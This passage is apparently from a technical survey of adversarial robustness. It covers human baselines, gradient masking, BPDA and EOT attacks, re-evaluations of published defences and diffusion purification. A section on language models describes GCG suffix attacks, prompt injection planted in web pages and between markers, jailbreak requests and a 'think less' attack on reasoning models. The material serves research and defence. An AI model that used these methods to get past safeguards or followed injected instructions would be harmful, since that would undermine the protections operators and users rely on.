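Both scores rise by about six points, so the network remains about 17 points behind people. Invalid images may make a perfect score impossible, but they do not explain why the network does worse than people.

The estimate of human performance is weak because it comes from three members of the research team. They knew CIFAR-10 and presumably knew the study's aim, and they were too few to show how much judgements vary in the population. They also labelled the altered images first, which may have made the clean versions easier. The team acknowledged the small sample and published some of the images as an online quiz.

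A larger panel would not remove two other problems. The estimate of 90.46% assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, but nobody checked this. Also, an image was judged invalid because one successful attack destroyed its original content. A different change within the same budget might fool the network while leaving the image recognisable to people, and the image would then belong in the test. The score of 79.49% may therefore overstate the network's robustness.

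The close match between the 89.8% ceiling and the human estimate of 90.46% is also less informative than it looks, because attacks aimed at a different network would produce different images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and colleagues that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images may grow as networks improve. Still, the study gives good reason to inspect altered images before attributing every remaining error to the network.

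### Robust classifiers and human categories

Even if people and robust networks misread some of the same images, robust training may not teach networks to see as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 participants from outside the research team. The researchers searched for images on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, for example where one labelled the image "lion" and the other "race car". They used an image generator to produce the candidates, so the pictures contained object-like shapes instead of static. Ten participants judged each of the 1,008 images by choosing between the two classes.

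On images designed to make it disagree with another model, each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average across models had to be near 50%, because exactly one model in each pair matches a person's answer. No model matched people far more often than the others, although this was possible. People agreed with one another much more often, and the majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's answer at least 85% of the time.

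A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree measurably more often with participants.

These images lie far outside the 4/255 budget, so the results do not contradict the models' robustness scores. Reznik and colleagues also chose them to be divisive, and everyday photographs would produce far more agreement. The experiment shows that training a network to keep its answer constant near real photographs leaves its class boundaries elsewhere largely undetermined. Even a network that reached the 90% ceiling on CIFAR-10 could therefore differ greatly from people on images altered in other ways.

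### Model size and computation in language models

Language models allow a similar study over a much wider range of sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They turned most of them into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, because success is easier to define for a classifier than for a chatbot. The attack success rate was the share of texts, among those the model had classified correctly, that it misclassified after the attacker added a short string of tokens.

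Size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to judge which of two words is longer. Larger Qwen2.5 chatbots refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, but they had also received safety training, which may work better on larger models.

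Attack success rates rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation to run more steps, both before and after adversarial training. Larger models took more computation to attack in absolute terms, partly because each query to a larger model takes more computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that, among chatbots with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, attacks on larger models needed more computation. Robustness to jailbreaks did not improve equivalently, and the benefit of size depended on the attack.

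Adversarial training improved robustness at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced GCG's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. To reach a given level of robustness, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation, because each example takes more operations.

Howe and colleagues then plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains an advantage if both sides increase their computation by the same factor. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who quadrupled the training computation would force the attacker only to double theirs.

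Using a larger model shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. If that continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more computation than defending it. But this extrapolates from results on small classifiers with one attack and one defence. Training on embedding attacks instead of GCG might also improve the defender's slope.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the Pythia data to estimate how the computation needed for defence grows with model size, N. Reducing the attack success rate below 10% took computation proportional to N^0.60, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation for adversarial training. Its original training needs about ten times as much, because all the Pythia models learned from the same amount of text, so defence becomes a smaller share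 of the total. This is consistent with the finding that larger models need more computation to defend, since the absolute amount still rises. Canale cautions that the training recipe varied with model size and that the result may not hold for current chatbots.

### More reasoning before the answer

A defender can also use extra computation when the model answers instead of when it trains. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from 2024 that work through a problem in text before answering. They varied only the amount of reasoning, with no adversarial training for these tasks and, except in the image tests, no special warnings to the models about attacks.

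In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore all text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Some attacks filled the space with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Others used a second language model that revised its attempts up to 25 times. In another test, the model had to use a web page to answer a question, and the attacker had planted instructions in the page to output a particular word.

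In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also improves performance on ordinary problems, whereas adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and the defender doesn't need to predict which attacks will come. However, the extra reasoning uses more compute on every query. In a few cases, a small increase in reasoning at first made the attack more successful, perhaps because the model needs some computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

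Results were worse for requests for harmful information, where more reasoning did not reliably reduce the attacking model's success rate. The attacker often found a wording for which an answer did not clearly break the rules, and human judges disagreed about whether some of the answers were harmful. As with the invalid images, the attacker succeeds partly by moving to cases where the correct response is unclear. Zaremba and colleagues note that before a model can apply rules to an unfamiliar case, it must be able to separate instructions from data, and must have clear rules and know them. Extra reasoning helps only with applying the rules.

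An attacker can also target the model's reasoning. The team designed a "think less" attack that tries to make the model answer with little reasoning, and suggested that other attacks might lure it into unproductive thought. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that Wu and colleagues found that more computation at inference can increase the risk when attackers can see the reasoning or when models act autonomously. The paper also reports that when extra inference computation improves performance on clean data, the improvement does not necessarily carry over to attacked data. Its experiments suggest that the extra computation helps most when training has already made the model fairly robust, so it may work better alongside adversarial training than as a replacement for it.

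## How gradient masking makes attacks fail

Most of the robust accuracies reported so far were measured with attacks that follow gradients. Such an attack succeeds only if an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget and the gradient leads to it. Gradient masking stops the gradient from leading to the example but does not remove the example, so the attack fails even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

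The two-value model used earlier to explain PGD shows how this can happen. The attack moved the input from (0.50, 0.20) to (0.47, 0.23), which changed the output from "yes" to "no". Suppose the model first rounds both values to two decimal places. Rounding doesn't change these two inputs, so the model still outputs "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. But a tiny change to either value no longer affects the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started, even if it starts from a random point.

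Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, used the same idea against CLEVER, a method that estimates a network's robustness from its gradients at randomly chosen points. He put a staircase function with 255 steps in front of an ordinary network. An 8-bit image file can hold only 256 brightness levels, so the staircase leaves such images unchanged, and every adversarial example saved in that format still works. CLEVER would still rate the network as extremely robust, because the gradient would be zero at all of its sample points.

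### When the scores grow too large for the arithmetic

Masking can also come from the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Most attacks try to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Write z for a class's score before conversion to a probability. In a model with two classes, the gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla_x L = p_{\text{wrong}}\,\big(\nabla_x z_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla_x z_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

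The bracket gives the direction that raises the wrong class's score relative to the correct class's. The probability of the wrong class, which multiplies the bracket, affects only the gradient's length.

Suppose the correct class leads by 1.1 and each step of an attack reduces the lead by 0.2. Six steps are enough to change the answer. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change which class scores higher for any input, so the model makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples. In the table, v stands for the bracket in the original model.

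| | Original scores | Scores multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the correct class | 1.1 | 110 |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.25 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸, stored as 0 |
| Gradient of the cross-entropy loss | 0.25 v | 0 |
| Gradient of the score difference | v | 100 v |

The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The probability of the wrong class is far below that, so the computer stores it as zero, and the gradient is also zero. An attack on the difference between the two scores avoids this because it never converts them to probabilities. Its gradient is 100 times larger than on the original model but points in the same direction. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so it takes the same six steps as on the original model.

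Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD hardly worked. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the same attack far more effective. They also pointed out that a plain score difference still depends on the scale of the scores, so an extreme enough rescaling could mask its gradient too. The loss they designed for AutoAttack removes this dependence:

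$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{best wrong}}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 3 and the next two score 2 and 1, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −100/200, which is still −0.5.

Zero gradients also occur in undefended models. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a bubble on a US ballot paper is blank or filled in. They were studying whether a compromised printing firm could print bubbles that look blank to voters but are counted as votes by a scanner. When they ran PGD on a 20-layer network trained on clear examples, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 test images. A linear classifier trained on the same images had no zero gradients.

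The task is easy, so the network's scores were very far apart. On one image with a zero gradient, they were 49.2 and −48.6. That gap of 97.8 corresponds to a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which a 32-bit number can still hold, though only with reduced precision. Many processors can be set to round such numbers to zero, which may have happened here. With a gap of 110, the probability would round to zero even without that setting.

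The choice of loss made a large difference to the results. Mahmood and colleagues trained another copy of the network on a dataset that also contained ambiguous marks, and attacked it with AutoAttack's version of PGD. With the cross-entropy loss, robust accuracy was 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 and rose to 64.7% at 16/255, although a larger budget can only help an attacker. With a loss on the score difference, robust accuracy was 0% at both budgets. (There are only two classes, so the team had to leave out the denominator of the DLR loss.)

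A zero gradient doesn't prove that a model is fragile. The network trained on clear examples kept 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 even under the score-difference attack. Masking inflated its measured robustness only at larger budgets. At 255/255, where the attacker can replace the whole image, accuracy stayed at 100% under the cross-entropy attack but fell to 0% under the score-difference attack.

### Defences that break the gradient by design

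Many defences put a step between the image and the classifier that gradients cannot pass through properly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call the result obfuscated gradients, to distinguish it from masking that a network learns in training. They describe three types, develop an attack technique for each, and test the techniques on defences from a single machine-learning conference.

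**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step that is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a list of ones and zeros that shows which levels the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so a small change in the value usually leaves the encoding unchanged.

The remedy is to use a differentiable stand-in, but only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The simplest case is a defence g that cleans up an image before passing it to a classifier f, as JPEG compression does. The cleaned image looks much like the original, so the attacker can treat g as if it returned its input unchanged:

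$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla f \ \text{ evaluated at } g(x)$$

Each step then works as follows:

1. Run the image through the real defence and the classifier.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier at the cleaned image.
3. Apply the resulting step to the original image.

In the two-value example, this restores the signs (−1, +1), and PGD succeeds again. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The attack works much worse or not at all if it also uses the stand-in on the forward pass, because it then optimises against a model that differs from the real one.

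For thermometer encoding, the stand-in is a ramp that rises gradually above each level. The defence's designers had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) without adversarial training, and 80% with it. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The 30% is well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding, probably because the designers had trained against a weaker attack that could not properly circumvent the encoding.

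**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices each time they process an image. One such defence resizes an ImageNet picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-by-331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 possible combinations. A gradient computed for one combination may be useless for the next.

Attackers can get around this by averaging. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

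$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

where t is one random transformation. At each step, the attacker draws several transformations, computes the gradient for each and moves along their mean. The method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), produces changes that work for most of the random choices at once. The designers of the resizing defence had tested it against attacks on a small fixed set of combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

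An attack on a randomised defence may need only a few random draws per step. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some of a network's internal units, and averaging ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to 0% at a perturbation size of 0.031. Averaging ten draws cuts the random part of the gradient to about a third, and errors in individual steps partly cancel over a long attack. Attackers can also combine EOT with BPDA, which completely defeated image quilting, a random and non-differentiable defence that rebuilds a picture from randomly chosen patches of clean images.

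**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long optimisation loop before classifying the image. The gradient passes back through every round of the loop. Over 200 rounds, multiplying it by 0.9 each time shrinks it by a factor of more than a billion, and multiplying it by 1.1 each time increases it by a factor of about 190 million.

Defense-GAN, a defence for handwritten digits, for example, searches for the picture closest to the input among those an image generator can produce, and classifies that picture instead. The attacker's remedy is re-parameterisation, which replaces the search over images with a search over the generator's own input, z. The attacker looks for a z whose picture h(z) is close to the original digit but gets the wrong label. A perfect version of the defence would return h(z) unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need a gradient through the defence's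 search loop.

Athalye's team found such pictures, which shows that an image is not safe just because the generator can produce it. But the actual defence uses an imperfect search that alters even these pictures, and this spoiled the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images. BPDA worked better against PixelDefend, which uses a similar loop on CIFAR-10 images, and cut its accuracy without adversarial training from the reported 46% to 9%. The practical evidence for re-parameterisation is therefore weaker than for the other two techniques.

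### Masking that appears during training

Adversarial training can also mask gradients unintentionally. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on single-step attacks lowers its loss by making the loss surface more curved instead of making its predictions more stable. Masking can also develop during training with ten-step attacks.

In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer network many times on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed between runs of the same setting. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight percentage points higher than under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The table shows how many runs out of ten were unstable at a learning rate of 0.1. The weight is the factor 1/λ that multiplies the stability term in TRADES.

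| Weight of the stability term | Batches of 128 images | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate also reduced instability. With a weight of 3 and batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a rate of 0.1 and none at 0.01. The problem was rarer on CIFAR-10, where one run in six was unstable even at a weight of 1.

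These runs kept the learning rate constant, although researchers usually lower it during training. When Li and colleagues lowered it, none of the three runs with a weight of 3 was unstable. All three with a weight of 1 still were, and their accuracy averaged 28.8% under PGD but only 4.8% under AutoAttack. Three runs per setting is a small sample, but the results suggest that the main danger is a low weight on stability, which someone would choose to preserve clean accuracy.

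Masking can lead someone who compares two networks using PGD to choose the less robust one. In one pair of runs with identical settings, the stable network had an accuracy of 24.4% under PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The unstable network had a higher accuracy under PGD (28.7%) but about half the accuracy under AutoAttack (10.4%).

The team also measured how far each attack was from finishing its search, with a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

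$$\text{FOSC}(x^{k}) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \big\langle x+\delta-x^{k},\ \nabla_x L(x^{k})\big\rangle$$

Here xᵏ is the image after k attack steps, and the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add the results. FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the gradient stayed as it is at xᵏ. In the two-value example without rounding, it is about 0.05 after the first PGD step and 0 at the final corner. In unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply after ten steps because the gradient kept changing direction and the attack did not settle. Plots of the loss around individual images were jagged. But FOSC would miss the masking in the ballot classifiers, because it is also zero when the gradient is zero.

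Li and colleagues traced the problem to the right-hand term of TRADES, which compares the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. When instability began, the gradient of this term with respect to the network's weights spiked, while the gradient of the ordinary classification term stayed steady. In some epochs, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, so the changes meant to mislead it were helping it. Logit pairing, an older group of methods, also compares the two sets of outputs, and researchers had already abandoned it because of masking.

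Some runs recovered without intervention. A large update to the weights briefly lowered clean accuracy, and FOSC fell back to nearly zero. The team's fix tries to trigger such an update on purpose:

1. After each epoch, compute FOSC on the validation images.
2. If it exceeds a threshold, add Gaussian noise to the training images in the first ten batches of the next epoch.
3. Never save a network whose FOSC is above the threshold as the best one so far.

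With a weight of 3 and the seeds that had produced unstable runs, the fix raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in stable runs. Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5% because the masking had inflated the earlier figure. The noise affects only ten of about 195 batches in an epoch, and computing FOSC adds little work because validation already includes a PGD attack. All these experiments used the same small architecture, so the threshold and the amount of noise may need adjusting for other architectures.

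### Masking against attackers who can only send queries

A white-box attacker can get around masking with the techniques above, but many real attackers can only send images to an online service and read the probabilities it returns. They can estimate a gradient by changing an image slightly in many random directions and measuring how the probabilities change. Square Attack uses a simpler method. It tries a random change and keeps it if the probability of the correct class falls relative to the other classes. Both methods depend on the returned probabilities, which the defender controls.

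*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for masking in this setting. The defence leaves the classifier unchanged and alters the probabilities it returns. It uses the model's real gradients to choose probabilities that steer the attacker in a misleading direction. The most likely class stays the same, so clean accuracy does not change. The alteration is fixed for a given image, so an attacker can't average it away as in EOT.

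The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.05 (about 13/255) and make at most 1,000 queries per image. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the defence cut the success rate of Square Attack from 99.4% to 30.7%, and that of another query attack, SignAttack, from 99.0% to 14.5%. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, it cut Square Attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but an older defence of the same general kind cut it further, to 26.7%.

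The returned probabilities are only partly misleading. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction they implied was on average 25 to 28 degrees away from the true one. At 27 degrees, a small step in the implied direction still makes about 89% as much progress as one in the true direction. A theorem in the paper implies that, at that angle, a random search with very small steps would wrongly accept or reject about 15% of its changes. This should slow an attack but not stop it, so the low success rates may be largely due to the limit of 1,000 queries.

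The tests with adaptive attacks are not very informative either. One attack, EOT, averages ten responses, but the defence gives the same response each time, so averaging has no effect. The other, PendulumAttack, was designed to exploit patterns in a defence's responses. The two attacks succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of ImageNet images, less often than the plain Square Attack with a per-value budget. Javeri and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows how the defence alters the probabilities and tries to undo the change.

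An attacker can also ignore the probabilities by computing the changes on a substitute model, a method known as a transfer attack. Success depends on the target's most likely class, which this defence never alters, so a fixed set of transferred images succeeds exactly as often with the defence as without it. The same is true of attacks that use only the predicted label, although these usually need more queries. The experiments included neither kind of attack.

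Thermometer encoding shows how well a transfer attack can bypass masking. Its designers' own white-box attack left the adversarially trained version with 80% accuracy, but adversarial images computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%. Without masking, a white-box attack should lower accuracy more than a transfer attack, as it did against the classifier of Mądry and colleagues.

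Athalye and colleagues also object to treating extra work for the attacker as robustness. They argue that a model is no more robust than another just because finding an adversarial example for it takes ten seconds instead of one. This is convincing for white-box attacks, where the defender has no control over the attacker's computer. An online service, however, can count queries, charge for them and block suspicious accounts. If these limits hold, forcing an attacker to use more queries prevents some attacks, but only those that need the model's probabilities.

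The defence also adds about 15% to the time per query and alters the probabilities for everyone, including honest users. On ImageNet, the changes to the individual probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, which means that 29 percentage points of probability moved from some classes to others. The altered probabilities don't affect users who need only the predicted label, but a service for those users could return only labels, which would give these attacks even less information.

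## Published defences attacked again by other researchers

The people who invent a defence usually run the first attacks on it, and masked gradients can mislead them. In a re-evaluation, other researchers run the published defence's code and check that they can reproduce the reported robust accuracy. They then work out how the defence operates, build an attack for it and measure robust accuracy again under the same perturbation budget. The budget has to stay the same because a large enough change to the input fools any classifier.

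A large drop in robust accuracy under a new attack is strong evidence that a defence is weaker than reported, because anyone can check each failure by running the model on the altered image. If accuracy does not drop, the result shows only that the attacks tried did not work. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

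### The record since 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without offering a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. The other two used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues had 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. A variant that trains partly on adversarial examples computed for an earlier network had 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015.

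The sample covered every qualifying paper from one conference, so the team could not have picked out the weak ones. Later researchers chose which defences to attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, selected partly for their teaching value, although the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

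These numbers do not give the share of all defences that would fail, because researchers rarely publish attacks that did not work and, according to Carlini and colleagues, the field no longer treats breaking a single defence as a research contribution. The AutoAttack study by Croce and Hein gives a better idea of how much robustness is typically overstated. They ran the same attacks on more than 50 models and found accuracy more than ten points below the reported figure for only 13. AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence, so the real overstatement could be larger.

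### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A defence from 2024 shows how such an evaluation proceeds. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan designed "Ensemble everything everywhere", which combines many predictions from one network:

1. **Several resolutions.** The defence shrinks the image to several sizes, adds noise to each copy, enlarges the copies to the original size and adds noise again. The network receives all of them together.
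2. **Several layers.** Small classifiers read the network's features at different depths, and each gives every class a score.
3. **A cautious vote.** A rule called CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. For each class, it then subtracts the highest remaining score across the layers. The final score for a class is its third-highest result, so one or two badly fooled layers should not decide the answer.

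The defence needed no adversarial training and only one pass through the network per image. Its designers reported more than 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They also showed that following the gradient towards "cat" from a blank image, with no limit on how much the image could change, produced cat-like features. Robust networks often have this property, so it seemed to be evidence that the defence did not mask its gradients.

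Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code. They plotted the loss around an image along two directions, one leading to an adversarial example and the other at right angles to it. The surface was full of spikes where a gradient attack could get stuck. When they fixed the defence's random choices, the spikes disappeared but a large dip remained. Averaging over many random choices also removed much of the roughness.

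They then added improvements to the attack one at a time. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs on 100 test images, at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaged over random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
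| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came when the team replaced CrossMax with a plain average to compute the attack, then tested the resulting images on the full defence, including CrossMax. These images worked better than images computed on the full defence, so CrossMax was mainly masking the gradient rather than making the network robust. This may be because the final score for a class depends on only a few of the layers' scores, and a small change to the image can switch which ones count.

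A second attack started from AutoAttack's version of PGD. It searched within three times the budget, then twice the budget, then the budget itself, which made promising directions easier to find. It reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. If an image counts as broken when either attack succeeds, accuracy falls to 10.9% and 13.6%. With only 100 images, these figures could be off by about six or seven points in either direction, much less than the drop of about 50 points on CIFAR-10.

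The first version of this report contained a serious error. Its attack ran in several stages, each starting from the images produced by the previous one. The code measured the budget from those images instead of the originals, so the allowed change grew with every stage and reached 80/255, ten times too large. A budget of that size lets an attacker change each pixel value by nearly a third of the brightness range. Fort found the bug, and the critics corrected their attack, withdrew the earlier results and merged their report with a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein.

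To prevent such errors, Zhang and colleagues now save the final images to disk and use a separate script to check them against the original pictures and the unmodified defence. The public version is still weak against the corrected attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's higher scores came from larger models, longer training and added adversarial training. They had not released those models, so nobody else could test them.

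The attack techniques all existed already, so the defence's inventors could have found the weakness with a more thorough evaluation. The critics argue that this is now usual.

### Warning signs and what they miss

Inventors can look for masking before they publish. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is not working properly:

- **A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.** The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
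- **A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.** The white-box attacker has more information.
- **An attack with no budget limit fails on some images.** Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole picture.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** This might mean trying 100,000 random changes within the budget.
- **A larger budget does not raise the success rate.** Every change within the smaller budget is also available under the larger one.

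Cross-entropy attacks on the ballot-paper classifiers sometimes succeeded less often as the budget grew (the fifth sign) and left accuracy at 100% when they could change the whole image (the third). "Ensemble everything everywhere" showed a version of the second sign, because an attack on a modified copy worked better than an attack on the defence itself.

The absence of these signs proves little, because most of them compare one attack with another and both attacks may fail for the same reason. Random sampling rarely finds adversarial examples even on fragile networks, because random changes mostly cancel out. The test with no limit on the size of the change is also easy to pass, since a rough gradient can be enough when the attacker may change the picture completely. The cat-like images from "Ensemble everything everywhere" showed that the gradient could guide large changes to an image,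 yet AutoAttack still missed most of the adversarial examples within 8/255.

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs of obfuscated gradients might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat them as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic and colleagues presented a defence that passed all five checks even though its apparent robustness came mainly from obfuscated gradients.

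Two other methods from 2022 test the attack more directly. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor and colleagues propose six measurements to make while an attack runs, each with a suggested fix. One detects when an attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that fails. Another detects when an attack stops before its loss has settled.

Zimmermann and colleagues developed a test that plants adversarial examples for the attack to find. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the test has four steps:

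1. Take the defended network and reset its final layer, so that its outputs no longer mean anything.
2. Retrain that layer so that every test image has another image nearby, within the budget, that gets a different answer.
3. Make sure that random search does not find these images too easily.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network and count how often it succeeds.

The test plants an adversarial example for every image, so any failure means the attack missed one that exists. The attack in the original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" passed on only 60% of images, so it was clearly too weak. A perfect pass would be less informative, because the planted examples depend on a new final layer and may be easier to find than the real ones.

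### Diffusion purification

The longest-running dispute concerns defences that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it. The defence adds random noise to the input and then removes it step by step. The diffusion model learned from clean images, so the cleaned picture should look like one, without the attacker's changes. This works with an ordinary classifier and needs no adversarial training. The noisy image is

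$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where x is the input, ε is a list of standard normal values and ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noising steps t grows. If ᾱₜ is 0.9, the noise has a typical size of 0.32 per value, about ten times as large as a change of 8/255.

The attack can still change the model's output more than the noise does. In a linear model with 3,072 weights of equal size, an attacker who shifts every value by 0.03 in the harmful direction moves the weighted sum by about 92 times the size of one weight. Noise of size 0.32 typically moves it by about 18 times that size, because most of its effects cancel out. The denoising has to remove the rest of the attacker's change. More noise would help with that but would also erase details that the classifier needs.

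The best-known defence of this kind is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* in 2022. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Several teams have since questioned that figure because DiffPure is unusually hard to attack. It runs a deep network hundreds of times in a row, so the gradient has to pass back through thousands of layers, and storing all their intermediate results takes too much memory. Every run also uses new random noise.

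BPDA avoids the long gradient calculation by assuming that the purifier returns its input unchanged. This assumption suits JPEG compression better than diffusion models. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion purifiers substantially alter even clean images.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) computed the gradient through the whole purification process without storing every calculation. It ran the purifier once and saved only the image after each step. Then, starting from the last step, it used the saved images to redo one step's calculations at a time, passed the gradient back through them and discarded them before moving to the previous step. This used less than a tenth of the memory that an earlier method needed.

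Their attack also uses a loss computed at several points before the final output. This loss measures the distance between the image at a given stage of adding noise and the matching image when the purifier removes it. Increasing this distance pushes the purifier away from a faithful reconstruction, and the loss's gradient passes through fewer layers than one that starts at the classifier. The attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 20% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and by more than 10% on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with earlier attacks.

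Other researchers also questioned the early tests. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, pointed out that the standard attacks were mostly designed for adversarially trained networks and might not suit purifiers. *ADBM* (2024), which introduces a new purifier, calls even the adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient and uses PGD with the full gradient, many steps and many random draws.

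#### How much of the robustness is luck

Much of DiffPure's protection seems to come from its random noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested this by giving the attacker the exact random choices in advance. It reports that purifiers could not remove the adversarial changes in that setting, and that they had mostly been avoiding attacks by making the effective attack direction unpredictable. A real attacker would not know the random choices, so this result is more useful for explaining how the defence works than for measuring its security.

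Randomness also matters when an attacker can try again. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, criticise evaluations that purify each adversarial image only once before checking the classifier's answer. If an image fools the system on 30% of random draws, a single test will miss the weakness 70% of the time, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. According to *DiffBreak*, diffusion purification collapses once the evaluation allows for repeated attempts. This matters more for a website that accepts repeated uploads than for a system that acts on each image once.

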